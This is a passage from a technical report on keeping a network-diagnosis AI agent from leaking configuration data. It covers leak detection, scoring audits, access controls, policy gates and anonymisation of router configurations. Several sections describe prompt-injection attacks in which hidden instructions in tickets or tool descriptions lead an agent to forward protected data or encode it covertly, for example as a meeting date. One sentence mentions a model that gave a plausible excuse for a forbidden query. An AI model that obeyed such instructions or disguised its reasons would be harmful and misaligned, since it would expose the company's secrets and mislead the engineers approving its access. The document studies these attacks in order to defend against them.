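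|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "10.1.8.25" | "0A010819", the same address in hexadecimal |
| Match after converting formats | "0A010819" | "Number 25 on the 10.1.8 network" |
| Planted canary | The invented monitoring password | A firewall rule described in words |
| Model as judge | "A contractor can get into everything" | Some indirect or technical paraphrases |
| Rebuilding the topology | Links spread over several replies | A leaked password |

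Exact matching takes little compute, but it can give false alarms on short values, since "17.3" may be a software version or a percentage. A canary avoids this because it appears nowhere else. The search can still miss a leaked canary if an attacker asks for it in an encoded form or a few characters at a time. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) accounts for both tactics in its tests of credential theft. Marlow should therefore decode common formats and join all the messages a recipient received before searching them.

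That study also describes a way to use canaries in a working system. The software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and the model sees only false ones. However, an attacker who can tell from the surrounding text which credentials work can avoid the false ones. The method also does not cover credentials in tool arguments.

A second language model can check for leaks by meaning rather than by matching strings. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 segments of recorded text. Searching for unique markers found 8% of the leaks, and adding patterns for data such as card numbers raised this to 18%. A small model acting as judge found 92.6%, and all the methods together found 93.4%. String searches would probably do better on network data, which contains many exact addresses and passwords, but they would still miss most descriptions of how the network is connected.

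The judge's weakness is false alarms. It flagged 6.2% of the harmless segments in this comparison, although the paper elsewhere gives the figure as 4.8%. If an agent leaked in 10 of 1,000 replies, the judge would find about 9 of the leaks but, at the 6.2% rate, would also flag about 61 harmless replies. The apparent leak rate would then be 7% instead of 1%. A person therefore has to check the flagged replies before Marlow can report a low rate. Replacing the judge with another model is a weaker check, because judges can agree by making the same mistakes. When Shim and colleagues swapped judges, one leak rate changed only from 52.2% to about 50.5%.

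None of these methods adds up what a recipient could learn about the topology from many harmless replies. To measure this, Marlow could give a person or a model everything the recipient received, ask for a list of the network's links, and compare the list with the true one. Suppose the network has ten links and the list contains eight, six of them correct. Precision, the share of listed links that are real, is 75%. Recall, the share of real links on the list, is 60%. The usual combined score is

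F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67.

Researchers have used this score on other kinds of graph. In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) rebuilt parts of knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, by questioning systems that answered from them, with a best F1 of 0.829. The score can also measure how well a defence works. *Illusion* (2026), which describes a defence for agent graphs, reports that adding false links cut an attacker's F1 from over 0.87 to 0.62. Neither result shows how well anyone could rebuild a computer network from an agent's replies.

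Parts of a rebuilt topology may be guessed, because many branches connect to a head office and many payroll servers sit behind a firewall. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had a model rebuild attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take, from varying amounts of information, at the least only the names of the security controls. Marlow could similarly ask for a list of links based only on what the recipient already knew, and attribute to the agent only the improvement over that list. It should also check the important links separately, since a list that gets nine links in ten right could still miss the branch's only tunnel.

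### When the label decides the result

A test can be flawed even if the recordings are complete. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their earlier experiment and found that the answer was partly built into its scoring program.

In the experiment, four small models had mock tools, including one that read an internal note and one that sent messages. In the honest test conditions, the tool descriptions were honest. In the hostile conditions, hidden instructions in the descriptions or in a summary of the tools told the agent to forward what it read. The scoring program took each run's condition as an input. If the condition was hostile and the agent had used at least two tools, the program could record a successful attack, even if the user's task required those tools. It counted the same behaviour in an honest condition as harmless. The experiment therefore appeared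 to show that hostile descriptions caused attacks.

Ahmed and Abbas wrote new scoring rules that used only what the agent had done and what the user had authorised. Of 70 runs that the old program had labelled as attacks or attempted attacks, 58 turned out to be authorised work. Three real transfers of the protected note remained, along with one case in which an agent forwarded a weather report without permission. For each transfer, the new program checked that the text sent was identical to the protected note. An exact match is strong evidence of a leak, but the check would miss a paraphrase.

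The earlier experiment passed its software tests because one of them contained the same mistaken assumption. Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple additional test that rescores the same recorded behaviour after changing only the condition label. If the score changes, the label is affecting it directly. A scoring program can pass this test and still be wrong. When two people reviewed 96 of the runs without knowing the conditions, they agreed with each other every time but disagreed with the new program on four.

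At Marlow, changing a run's label from "attack" to "no attack", or from "redacted" to "not redacted", should never change its leak rate. Changing the recipient can legitimately change the rate, because whether sharing an item counts as disclosure depends partly on whether the recipient was entitled to it. The scoring program therefore needs data on who received each item and what the rules allowed, but not on the result Marlow hopes for.

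The audit found two other problems that Marlow could easily repeat. The defences named in the records had never been switched on, so the "defended" and "undefended" prompts were identical. The test software also could not interpret the output from 84 of the 180 distinct requests, including all 45 for one model. Ahmed and Abbas keep these 84 in the total but do not count them as evidence that the agent resisted. If Marlow's agent crashes before replying, that run should have its own category too.

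The experiment had 10,200 recorded runs, but most were exact repeats because the models always chose the most likely next word. The corrected number is 180, based on only 15 different tasks.

### What 12 cases can show

NetInjectBench has a similar limit, because Shayoni and colleagues' 12 cases on sensitive information come from only four scenarios, each tried on three models. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one.

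The textbook interval works badly with so few cases. It is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of cases. For 12 failures in 12 cases, it gives 100% with no uncertainty. For 11 in 12, it runs from 76% to an impossible 107%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that the formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), an approximation that needs large samples. For simple pass-or-fail tests, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations with 15 samples in which the 95% Wilson interval contained the true rate 95.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a standard alternative.

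With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 11 failures in 12 cases, p = 0.917 and z²/n = 0.320. The formula becomes (0.917 + 0.160 ± 0.224) ÷ 1.320, which gives an interval of 65% to 99%. When every case fails, the lower limit simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²), and when none fails, the upper limit is z² ÷ (n + z²).

| Setting | Forbidden actions | 95% Wilson interval |
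|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |
| Safety prompt | 11 of 12 | 65% to 99% |
| Policy gate | 0 of 12 | 0% to 24% |

Twelve cases are enough to show a very large difference, such as the one between the policy gate and no defence. They are too few to show whether the safety prompt helped, since its result differed from no defence by only one case. They also cannot show that the gate is nearly perfect, because on this evidence alone it could still fail on almost a quarter of similar attacks. An engineer could learn more by reading the gate's rule for topology queries than by running another dozen cases.

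Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the 12 cases as independent. If the three models tend to fail on the same scenarios, the evidence is closer to four independent cases than 12. Four failures in four cases give an interval of 51% to 100%.

Claims about rare leaks need far more data. For the upper limit to fall below 1% with no leaks, z² ÷ (n + z²) must be less than 0.01, so n must be at least 381. A single leak raises the requirement to 563 runs. The 240 attack cases in NetInjectBench are too few, because even the gate's perfect score on them gives an upper limit of 1.58%. A true rate just under 1% would still mean about ten leaking runs per thousand tickets.

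Marlow cannot reach 381 by counting ten items in each of 39 runs, because items in the same configuration tend to leak together. Running the payroll ticket 381 times would support a claim only about that ticket. Bowyer and colleagues found that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem were also unreliable for small sets of related questions, even with the standard correction for grouping. To claim that its agent leaks in under 1% of tickets, Marlow would need several hundred different tickets, chosen to resemble the ones it receives.

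## Limiting what the agent can read

If R1's monitoring password never enters the model's input, the agent cannot reveal it, even when it follows a hidden instruction or writes a careless summary. This is more reliable than a prompt that forbids repeating passwords, which depends on the model's judgement every time. However, a user can still paste a configuration into the chat, as some ShowNet engineers did, and the agent can still combine permitted facts into a sensitive one. Restricting reads also cannot protect items 7, 8 and 9, because the agent needs them for the payroll diagnosis. For the other seven items, Marlow can restrict reading on the device, in the tool server, or at a policy gate that checks each tool call.

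### On the device

*Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018; RFC 8341) sets out the standard way to restrict NETCONF users. The model, known as NACM, puts users into groups and gives each group an ordered list of rules. A rule can specify a branch of the configuration tree, the operations it covers, and whether to permit or deny them. The device applies the first rule that matches.

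If no rule matches, NACM by default permits reads and denies writes. The exception is data that a YANG module's designer has marked "default-deny-all", which the device leaves out of its replies unless a rule grants access. The marking protects new kinds of sensitive data before an administrator has written rules for them. But the device checks the marking only if no rule matches. An administrator's group often has a rule that permits everything, which lets an agent logged in as an administrator read the marked data too.

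To check R1's route back to the branch, Marlow's agent needs only the routing table. Marlow could change the read default to "deny" and add one rule, shown here in simplified notation:

```
group        diagnosis-agent
path         /routing/ribs      ! the routing tables
operations   read
action       permit
```

If the agent now asks for everything on R1, it gets the routing tables but not items 1 to 6. It still learns that traffic for the branch goes through Tunnel1, but not that the branch has no other link. The new default applies to every group, so the engineers need their own rule that lets them read the rest.

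The device omits forbidden data without returning an error. This avoids confirming that the data exists, as a refusal would, but it can mislead an agent, which cannot tell a missing backup link from a hidden one. NACM counts denied operations, writes and notifications but not omitted reads, so Marlow could not learn from these counters that its agent keeps asking for passwords.

NACM does not control access to files, so its rules do not protect a saved copy of the configuration. It also does not filter the contents of notifications, so a user who may receive a type of notification receives all the data in it. Bierman and Bjorklund warn that the same sensitive value can appear in more than one branch, so a rule that covers only one branch leaves the value readable in the others.

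SNMP, an older protocol that operators use mainly for monitoring, has a similar control. It arranges data in a numbered tree, and a view lists the branches that a user or password can read. If Marlow ties item 3, the SNMP password "heron-42", to a view of the traffic counters, the agent can still measure the load on the tunnel, but a thief who obtains the password can read only those counters through SNMP.

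Neither control applies to the command line, where a device can use the TACACS+ protocol to check with a central server whether a user may run each command. Marlow could permit "show ip route" and refuse "show running-config", which prints the active configuration. This would suit an agent like ShowNet's chatbot, whose model composed its own commands. However, TACACS+ permits or refuses a whole command, so it cannot hide individual lines of the output. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which could miss a command such as "show tech-support" that prints the output of many others, including the configuration.

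### In the tool server

A tool server can give the agent only part of the data it receives from a device. *Six MCP security gaps when AI tools access network infrastructure*, an article by the network software company CodiLime, contrasts a tool that runs any command on any device with narrow tools, such as one that returns the status of a single interface. Narrow tools let the programmer, rather than the model, decide what can be read.

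For the payroll ticket, a useful narrow tool would report whether traffic from A to B is allowed and which rule decides. An ordinary program reads FW1's rules in order and returns only the first that matches. The agent checks 10.6.0.20, a computer on the branch's new floor, and the tool reports that FW1's final rule, which denies everything not already permitted, blocks it from payroll. The agent then checks an old branch address from the inventory, and the tool reports that item 9 would have let it through. These two results are enough to diagnose the fault, and the agent never receives item 10, the contractor's rule.

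| | Full-configuration tool | Rule-decision tool |
|---|---|---|
| Question to FW1 | "Show the configuration" | "Can 10.6.0.20 reach payroll on port 443?" |
| What enters the model's input | Every rule and name on FW1 | The deciding rule |
| Items from FW1 after the diagnosis | 8, 9 and 10 | 8 and 9 |

Bilal and colleagues point out that operators already have tools for reasoning about configurations and reachability, so Marlow could use those for the analysis. It would have to limit the questions the agent can ask, because someone who can make the agent ask about one address after another can slowly map the firewall's policy. Guessing the contractor's address this way would take a long time, since IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses. But if the tool also accepted ranges, a single question about all outside addresses could return item 10.

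### Whose permissions the agent uses

The simplest way to connect an agent to a network is to give it one account that can read every device. The agent can then read FW1 for a contractor who could not log in to FW1 directly. CodiLime describes two further problems. The device's log shows the name of the shared account, so an investigator cannot see who made the request, and anyone who breaks into the tool server gets lasting access to every device.

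If the agent acts with the requesting user's permissions, a device that would refuse a contractor's direct request also refuses it when it comes through the agent. An instruction hidden in a ticket can't give the agent more access than the user has. But the user may be an engineer who can read everything, so the agent should normally have fewer permissions than the user, and never more.

The branch manager who opened the payroll ticket is not allowed to read FW1, so an agent with the manager's permissions could not find the fault. Marlow should let the engineer who takes the ticket start the diagnosis, and treat the reply to the manager as a separate step.

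### Rules for a policy gate

A gate can also take the task into account. NetInjectBench's designers did not publish their gate's rule for reads, but Marlow's gate could compare each proposed read with a record like this one:

| What the gate checks | Record for the payroll ticket | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The firewall engineer on duty | The company login |
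| For which ticket | The payroll ticket, open and assigned to this engineer | The ticket system's own fields |
| Which devices | R1, R2 and FW1 | The inventory's path from the branch to payroll |
| What data | Routes, interface addresses and rule decisions | Marlow's standard list for connection faults |
| For how long | Until the ticket closes, at most four hours | The ticket system and a clock |

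None of this information comes from the ticket's description or from the model, because an attacker can influence both. Suppose the supplier's ticket about slow file transfers again contains a request for every outside address that FW1 permits. The gate rejects the request because a complete list of rules is not among the permitted data. It would also reject a request made after the four hours or for a device off the path.

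The gate has no information about why the agent makes a request. If the hidden text prompts the agent to check only whether one particular address can reach payroll, the request fits the record and the gate allows it. Deciding whether the answer may go to the supplier requires a check on the recipient.

### Checking every recipient before the read

In *Position*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues argue that a system should check the permissions of everyone involved before any content reaches the model. Their example is an email assistant. Bob writes to Alice to arrange a meeting, and a hidden instruction tells the assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose that number as the date. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it.

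The same attack would work on a ticket. The payroll server's address ends in 25, and a reply that proposes sending an engineer on the 25th discloses that number to anyone who knows the code. A program that searches replies for addresses would not detect this.

Bhatt and colleagues call filters on inputs and outputs probabilistic, meaning that they catch an attack only some of the time. They argue that better filters would not be enough, because Alice's manager could send the same question about revenue for good reasons, so the text alone does not show whether the answer is allowed. That depends on who will receive the answer, which a program can look up. If Bob may not read the revenue, the assistant either leaves it out of the model's input, so that the model cannot encode it, or first asks Alice for explicit consent.

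The argument is sound, but its guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **The permissions are right.** Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can contain mistakes and change over time. A check against a wrong list gives the same wrong answer every time.
- **The system knows all the recipients before it reads.** This is realistic for an email to Bob. A ticket may gain new readers for years, and a web search adds a search company that no one would think of as a participant.
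- **Each piece of content has its own permissions.** Documents usually do. R1's configuration is one file containing six items with different proper readers, so Marlow would first have to split it up.
- **Permitted facts stay harmless in combination.** The check looks at each piece of content separately, so it would not detect a conclusion that the model draws from several pieces.

The paper demonstrates the attack but does not measure how much useful work an assistant can still do under the rule. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product uses a related method, but it controls which documents a model is trained on and who may use that model, rather than what an agent reads during a task.

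Applied strictly to the payroll ticket, the rule would stop the agent from reading FW1, because the manager will see the reply. Splitting the work into two runs solves this. The first run diagnoses the fault for the engineer. The second writes to the manager, and its input contains only the ticket and two facts that the engineer has confirmed: the fault is in the network, and a fix is due today. The second run cannot encode the payroll address in a date because it never received the address.

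### What MCP and the IETF drafts specify

Marlow would have to build most of this itself. Authorisation is optional under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification (*Authorization*, 2026). The specification's authorisation procedure covers connections over HTTP and uses OAuth, a standard by which a program gets a token that lets it act for a user within stated limits, called scopes. The specification advises against using this procedure for a server that runs as a local program. Such a server takes its credentials from its environment, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software.

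MCP therefore helps decide whether a client may connect to a server. CodiLime points out that MCP has no standard way to decide whether a particular user may run a particular tool on a particular router at a given moment. A token for Marlow's server could carry a scope called "read-routes", but Marlow's programmers would have to define that scope and enforce it on every call.

Recent versions of the Model Context Protocol let a server ask for additional scopes when a task needs them, so access can widen in steps (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes the protocol, the July 2026 version clarifies that a client should keep its earlier scopes when it asks for more. This avoids repeated logins, but permissions accumulate during a long task unless the server revokes them.

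The drafts that adapt MCP to networks give little guidance on reads. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Extensions for Network Equipment Management* (Zeng, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei Internet-Draft that expired in May 2026, makes each router an MCP server. The router offers narrow reads of single interfaces and branches of the YANG tree, but it also offers its entire running configuration as plain text and up to 10,000 lines of its log. The draft requires role-based access control for "configuration commands", which probably means commands that change something. For users who lack permission, it defines a general error whose first recommended remedy is to "escalate role". This is poor advice for an agent, which may respond by asking for more access. The draft requires devices to remove passwords from logs and protocol traces, but it doesn't mention removing them from the configuration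 text that the model receives.

In the July 2026 version of their draft, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that MCP has no built-in enforcement and that it remains unclear whether a request comes from the user, the agent or a shared system account. They suggest labelling tools with their risk level and any need for human approval, but leave the labels optional. In their sample code, the tool for configuring devices takes a "credential ID" that could have selected a different login for each user, but the code never uses it. Instead, requests from all users go through a shared account, using administrator passwords written into the program.

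### MCP-Diag

*MCP-Diag* (Lodha, Panchal and Kulkarni, 2026) shows how a server can implement some of these controls. The system gives a model a few standard network tools, including ping (which tests whether a machine responds), traceroute (which lists the routers on the way to a machine) and dig (which looks up domain names).

1. The model proposes a tool call, and the client sends it to the server.
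2. The server stops and asks the user for confirmation. Without it, the server does not run the tool.
3. A separate program converts the tool's text output into fields with fixed names, such as the address of each router on the path.
4. The model receives the fields and writes the answer.

The server enforces the confirmation, so a hidden instruction cannot make the model skip it. But in the published algorithm, the confirmation request shows the command without its arguments. A user may approve "dig" without noticing that the name to look up contains a password, which the lookup would send to whoever runs the name server.

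MCP-Diag converts tool output into fields, which makes it easy for a program to remove the sensitive ones, but MCP-Diag does not remove them. The model receives the same information in 3.7 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Even a modest tool like traceroute, run inside Marlow's network, shows which routers lie between the branch and payroll.

Lodha and colleagues tested MCP-Diag on 500 popular websites. The model had to trace the route to each site and report the address of the third router. MCP-Diag succeeded every time, while a version that gave the model raw text failed in 0.4% of trials. The delay was under 0.9%. The researchers switched off the confirmation step because waiting for people would have distorted the timing, so they did not test the main safety control. They also did not count disclosures or let the system read configurations.

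### How well deployed servers restrict access

In July 2026, Padilla searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed 640 (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Padilla then tested 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Some of those 380 used other protection, such as a fixed token or an API key, so the figure overstates how many were open. In one of the four scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential, which is a better measure of open access. Across the confirmed servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run operating-system commands without access controls.

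Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, used a program to trace whether a sensitive value, such as a password, could pass through the servers' code into a tool's result, an error message or a log. Of 10,655 servers, 6,657 handled sensitive information and 1,317 (12.4% of the total) had at least one such path. Requiring a login would not close these paths, because a permitted user can trigger the leak with a permitted call. A path in the code does not prove that anyone received a secret, and a password in a local log may be seen only by people allowed to see it.

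Neither survey shows how common these faults are among servers for network equipment. Padilla could reach only servers on the public internet, and some of those may be open on purpose. A company would normally keep a server for its routers on an internal network, but that server can still have the kind of fault that Yan and colleagues found.

### Faults where nobody thought to look

Network engineers have good reason to dislike these limits, because no one knows which information the agent needs until the fault is found. The table lists seven of Marlow's ten items as unneeded, but if the firewall rule had been correct, the cause might have been a flaw in version 17.3 of R1's software, and item 1 would have been essential. A gate that allows reads only on the path between the branch and payroll would also hide a misconfigured device elsewhere that was using the same addresses. ShowNet's engineers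 gave their best ratings to answers that drew on both documents and live devices.

Staged access is a compromise. The agent starts with little and asks for more when it gets stuck.

| Stage | What the agent can read | Who allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers from narrow tools about R1, R2 and FW1 | The gate, automatically |
| 2 | All routes, interfaces and firewall rules on those three devices | The engineer on the ticket |
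| 3 | The same data on other devices | A second engineer, for one hour |

No stage includes passwords or keys, because a diagnosis rarely needs their values. If the tunnel fails because R1 and R2 hold different keys, a tool can compare them and report that they differ. Marlow could also disguise the values in the wider reads, so the agent can track them without seeing what they are.

Human approval works only if the engineer can judge the request. Claude Fable described its forbidden query in Reco's test as a precaution, and a model that has followed a hidden instruction may give an equally sensible reason for reading every firewall rule. On the approval screen, the gate should therefore list the devices, the kind of data, and who can read the ticket. Approval requests should also be rare, because an engineer who has to approve every ping, as MCP-Diag requires, will probably soon stop reading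 them.

None of the studies discussed here measures how many more faults an agent misses when it can read less. ShowNet's ratings compare sources of information, not amounts of access. The studies also don't report how often engineers approve a wider read that an attacker has prompted. A direct test would plant faults in an emulated network, some of them on devices the ticket gives no reason to suspect, and run the same agent separately with full configurations, narrow tools and staged access. It would count the faults found and the sensitive items that entered the model's input in each run. Marlow could start with less work by counting how many of its closed tickets involved a fault on a device that the first stage would have hidden.

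## Removing or disguising sensitive values before the model sees them

Marlow's agent has to compare two address ranges to diagnose the payroll fault, but it doesn't need the real addresses to detect that they differ. A program between the tools and the model can change the values before they reach the model. Redaction removes a value. Consistent substitution replaces it with the same stand-in wherever it appears. Structural anonymisation adds false links or devices so a reader cannot tell which parts of the topology are real.

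The table applies redaction and substitution to six lines from Marlow's configurations.

| Original line | After redaction | After consistent substitution |
|---|---|---|
| snmp-server community heron-42 | snmp-server community (removed) | snmp-server community secret1 |
| description Leased line, Orrin Foods | description (removed) | description Leased line, customer1 |
| address 10.6.0.1/24 | address (removed) | address 10.176.14.1/24 |
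| name PAYROLL 10.1.8.25 | name PAYROLL (removed) | name PAYROLL 10.181.203.25 |
| permit 10.5.0.0/24 to PAYROLL port 443 | permit (removed) to PAYROLL port 443 | permit 10.178.91.0/24 to PAYROLL port 443 |
| permit 198.51.100.7 to any | permit (removed) to any | permit 203.0.113.7 to any |

Redaction suits values that the agent never needs. Here it removes too much, because the agent can no longer see that FW1 admits the wrong range. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, warns that aggressive redaction may remove key signals. Even redacting passwords can hide a fault. If Marlow's monitoring system logs in with "heron-24" by mistake, the agent sees "(removed)" for both that password and the correct one, whereas substitution would show secret1 and secret2.

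In the substituted version, the branch uses 10.176.14.0/24 and the firewall admits 10.178.91.0/24, so the mismatch is still visible. The agent recommends admitting 10.176.14.0/24, and the program translates this back to 10.6.0.0/24 for the engineer. The program has to use the same substitute values in the ticket, the inventory and the logs, or the agent will mistake one machine for several.

### Keeping subnets intact

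A subnet is a block of addresses that start with the same bits. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and "/24" means that the first 24 identify the subnet. Prefix-preserving substitution keeps addresses from the same subnet together, because two addresses that share exactly their first k bits get replacements that also share exactly their first k bits.

One way to do this is to work through each address from left to right, using a secret key and the bits already passed to decide whether to flip the next one:

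new bit i = old bit i XOR f(key, old bits 1 to i − 1)

The function f gives 0 or 1, and XOR flips the bit when f gives 1. If two addresses share their first k bits and differ at the next, f gives the same results for both through bit k + 1. Their stand-ins therefore also share the first k bits and differ at the next.

In binary, 5 is 00000101 and 6 is 00000110, so addresses beginning 10.5 and 10.6 share their first 14 bits, eight from the "10" and six from the second number. Their stand-ins, which begin 10.178 and 10.176, also share their first 14 bits, because 178 is 10110010 and 176 is 10110000.

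Suppose a branch computer at 10.6.0.20 sends its traffic through R2 at 10.6.0.1. Both must be in the same /24 subnet, and replacing their addresses with random stand-ins would break this relationship. Suppose also that someone has mistyped a second computer's address as 10.7.0.20. This is a real fault, because it puts that computer outside R2's subnet.

| | Original pair | Bits shared | Prefix-preserving stand-ins | Random stand-ins |
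|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working computer | 10.6.0.20 and 10.6.0.1 | 27 | 10.176.14.20 and 10.176.14.1 | 10.88.3.40 and 10.201.77.9 |
| Mistyped address | 10.7.0.20 and 10.6.0.1 | 15 | 10.177.58.20 and 10.176.14.1 | 10.19.240.6 and 10.201.77.9 |

With random stand-ins, both computers appear to be in the wrong subnet. The agent would report a fault on the working computer and could not tell which fault was real.

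Preserving prefixes also reveals information about the original addresses. Someone who knows that 10.176.14.20 stands for 10.6.0.20 can work out that the original of 10.178.91.0 begins 10.4 or 10.5, because the two disguised addresses share exactly their first 14 bits. According to *SDLog* (2025), a paper on finding sensitive information in software logs, most tools for anonymising logs allow this kind of risk because data without the address hierarchy is much less useful. The paper describes Crypto-PAn, by Xu and colleagues, as one of the earliest and most influential prefix-preserving methods.

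### From research data to Netconan

Researchers began working on ways to anonymize router configurations because network owners, afraid of exposing their designs, customers and mistakes, refused to share real ones for study. Maltz, Zhan and colleagues (2004), in *Structure Preserving Anonymization of Router Configuration Data*, describe a program that hashes every word not on a list of harmless ones. They collected the list from Cisco's command guides, so the program keeps "ethernet" but normally hashes a customer's name. For addresses, they used a prefix-preserving method that leaves special values, such as subnet masks, unchanged.

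They anonymised 4.3 million lines from 7,655 routers in 31 networks. To check that the anonymised data was still useful, a colleague with access to the originals ran the same analysis programs on both versions. The programs compared the number of interfaces, the number of subnets of each size and the overall routing design. In a longer paper with the same title, Maltz, Zhan and colleagues (2009) reported using the method on hundreds of networks.

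The open-source tool Netconan does a similar job. Fraint (2018) announced it to a mailing list of network operators in *Network Info Anonymizer*, arguing that changing every address destroys the structure that makes a configuration worth sharing. Netconan's developers were still updating the code in December 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

PyPI's *Netconan network configuration anonymization utilities* lists what the tool can replace: passwords, addresses, the numbers that identify networks on the internet, and any words the user names. Netconan replaces passwords in common formats with substitutes in the same format, so other programs can still read the file. The substitutes depend on a secret value called the salt, and files processed with the same salt get matching substitutes. Netconan can also use the salt to restore the original addresses, so Marlow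 would have to guard it as carefully as the configurations.

By default, Netconan keeps the last eight bits of each address unchanged, as the stand-ins in the tables do. The payroll server's address therefore still ends in 25, and a reply could disclose that number in encoded form, for example as a date. A setting turns this behavior off.

None of this hides the topology. A reader can map the network by finding interfaces that share a subnet, and prefix preservation keeps that relationship. The contractor's rule (item 10) also remains, with only its address changed.

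### False links

ConfMask, which Wang, Men and colleagues (2024) built for sharing configurations, hides the topology by adding false links. It relies on k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least k − 1 others in some chosen respect. ConfMask matches routers by their number of links to other routers. At Marlow, if FW1 counts as a router, R1 stands out because it has two links while R2 and FW1 have one each. Adding a false link between R2 and FW1 gives all three devices two links, so k = 3.

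A careless false link is easy to find. If it has no routing settings, it is obviously unused. If it has a very high cost, which tells routers to avoid it, a simulation will show that no traffic crosses it. If its cost is too low, it draws traffic off the real paths, and the configuration no longer describes how the network behaves. For protocols that use costs, ConfMask gives the false link the same cost as the cheapest real path between its two ends. It then adds filters wherever a router would otherwise choose the false link over the real route. R2's configuration might look like this afterwards, with comments added for explanation:

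```
interface Port1
  address 10.176.14.1/24
interface Port2                             ! false link to FW1
  address 172.20.4.1/30
refuse route to 10.181.203.0/24 via Port2   ! payroll traffic stays on the tunnel
```

ConfMask also adds copies of the network's computers, with their own filters, so that a filter alone does not reveal which routes are real. It does not disguise passwords or addresses; tools such as Netconan handle those.

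The filters are meant to preserve what the paper calls functional equivalence. All original routers, computers and links must remain, and a path between two original computers must exist in the new version if and only if it existed in the old one. The paper shows why this matters with an example involving an earlier tool, NetHide. A router wrongly marks some traffic as low priority, which causes delays. NetHide adds a false link that appears to carry the traffic around that router, so an engineer who follows the path misses the mistake.

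On eight test networks with 10 to 161 routers, three of them with real configurations, ConfMask preserved every path between the original computers, while NetHide preserved about 15% on average. Wang and colleagues also used a program to extract rules about each network's behaviour, such as which routers can reach each other. Even with every path preserved, ConfMask kept 91.3% of these rules, compared with 65.2% for NetHide. ConfMask took about six minutes on the slowest network. It lengthened the configurations by about 25% on average in the evaluation, although the paper's introduction gives about 10%.

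It protects routes only modestly. With the default settings, pairs of edge routers had an average of 1.93 distinct paths between them, so someone trying to identify the real one would often have only two to choose from.

ConfMask does not hide the number of routers, which can reveal how large a company is. Its designers left this for later work because each false router needs a complete configuration that looks as if a person wrote it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built NetCloak, which the paper's abstract calls ScaleGuard, to address this problem. It adds false routers and computers, generates complete configurations that resemble the originals, and keeps the network functionally equivalent. It also applies a version of k-anonymity to the number of links each router has. They tested it on 12 networks. At Marlow, a few false routers could make one branch look like several.

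### What a live agent would need

ConfMask and NetCloak prepare files for sharing. The ConfMask paper mentions troubleshooting with ChatGPT, but it assumes that the reader cannot send pings or traceroutes to the real network. A network agent routinely sends both. If Marlow's agent asks R2 for the state of Port2, the router returns an error because the port does not exist. To keep up the disguise, a program would have to invent a believable reply, including traffic counts that fit those on the real links.

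The program would also have to restore the real values in the agent's answers and remove any claims about false devices. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, measured how accurately values can be restored in personal documents. In English, the best system correctly restored at least 99% of its placeholders in summaries and letters written by two small models. In Russian, it restored only 94.6% of names, mainly because it got the grammatical forms of surnames wrong. Network addresses don't change form with grammar. Still, if each placeholder independently has a 1% chance of failing, about one in ten answers containing ten addresses will have an error. Beskorovainyi built the system and tested it on invented documents.

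A live network also changes, and if ConfMask chose new false links after every change, a reader could compare two versions and discard the links that appeared in only one. The false parts would have to stay the same as the real network changed. Functional equivalence also compares paths only in the network as configured, not after a failure. If the tunnel to the branch failed, an agent reading the disguised topology might expect traffic to move to the false link and tell the engineer that the branch had a backup.

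Stand-in addresses are most dangerous in commands. An untranslated command to admit 10.176.14.0/24 would leave the branch locked out of payroll. If the stand-in were a public address, the same mistake could admit a stranger who owns it. Translating a whole subnet is straightforward because prefix-preserving substitution turns one subnet into another, but translation fails for other ranges. For example, the ends of the range 10.5.0.0 to 10.6.255.255 have stand-ins beginning with 10.178 and 10.176, so the disguised range would run backwards.

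Once the program has put the real addresses back, the answer is suitable for the engineer but not for the branch manager, so Marlow still has to control where each answer goes.

### Secrets in free text

Netconan's example includes the comment "This is intentionet's sensitive comment". The tool replaces the company's name, because the user listed it, and leaves the rest. At Marlow, it would leave the description "Only link to branch R2" on R1's tunnel, and that description discloses item 5. If Marlow had also used ConfMask, a reader could tell from the same description that R2's other link was false.

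A longer list of sensitive words helps only if someone thinks of every word. It can also damage the file, because Netconan replaces a listed word even when it appears inside a longer word. Listing "sea" as an abbreviation for Seattle would alter "research".

Maltz and colleagues deleted all comments instead. They had noticed that "global" and "crossing" each appear in Cisco's guides as harmless words, but together name a large internet provider. Deletion is safer, but it also removes descriptions such as "Branch staff" that would help a diagnosis.

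Even a good detector is likely to miss something in a long document. A detector that independently finds each sensitive value 97% of the time has a 55% chance (1 − 0.97²⁶) of missing at least one of 26. In Beskorovainyi's test, English documents had about 26 sensitive values each, and the best existing tools left at least one fully visible in 58% of them. Beskorovainyi's own system reduced this to 0.2%, but the test documents came from the same generator that had guided its development. A router configuration can have many more than 26 values. Passwords are easier to find there than in a letter because they follow known commands, but those commands don't help a detector find sensitive values within free-text descriptions.

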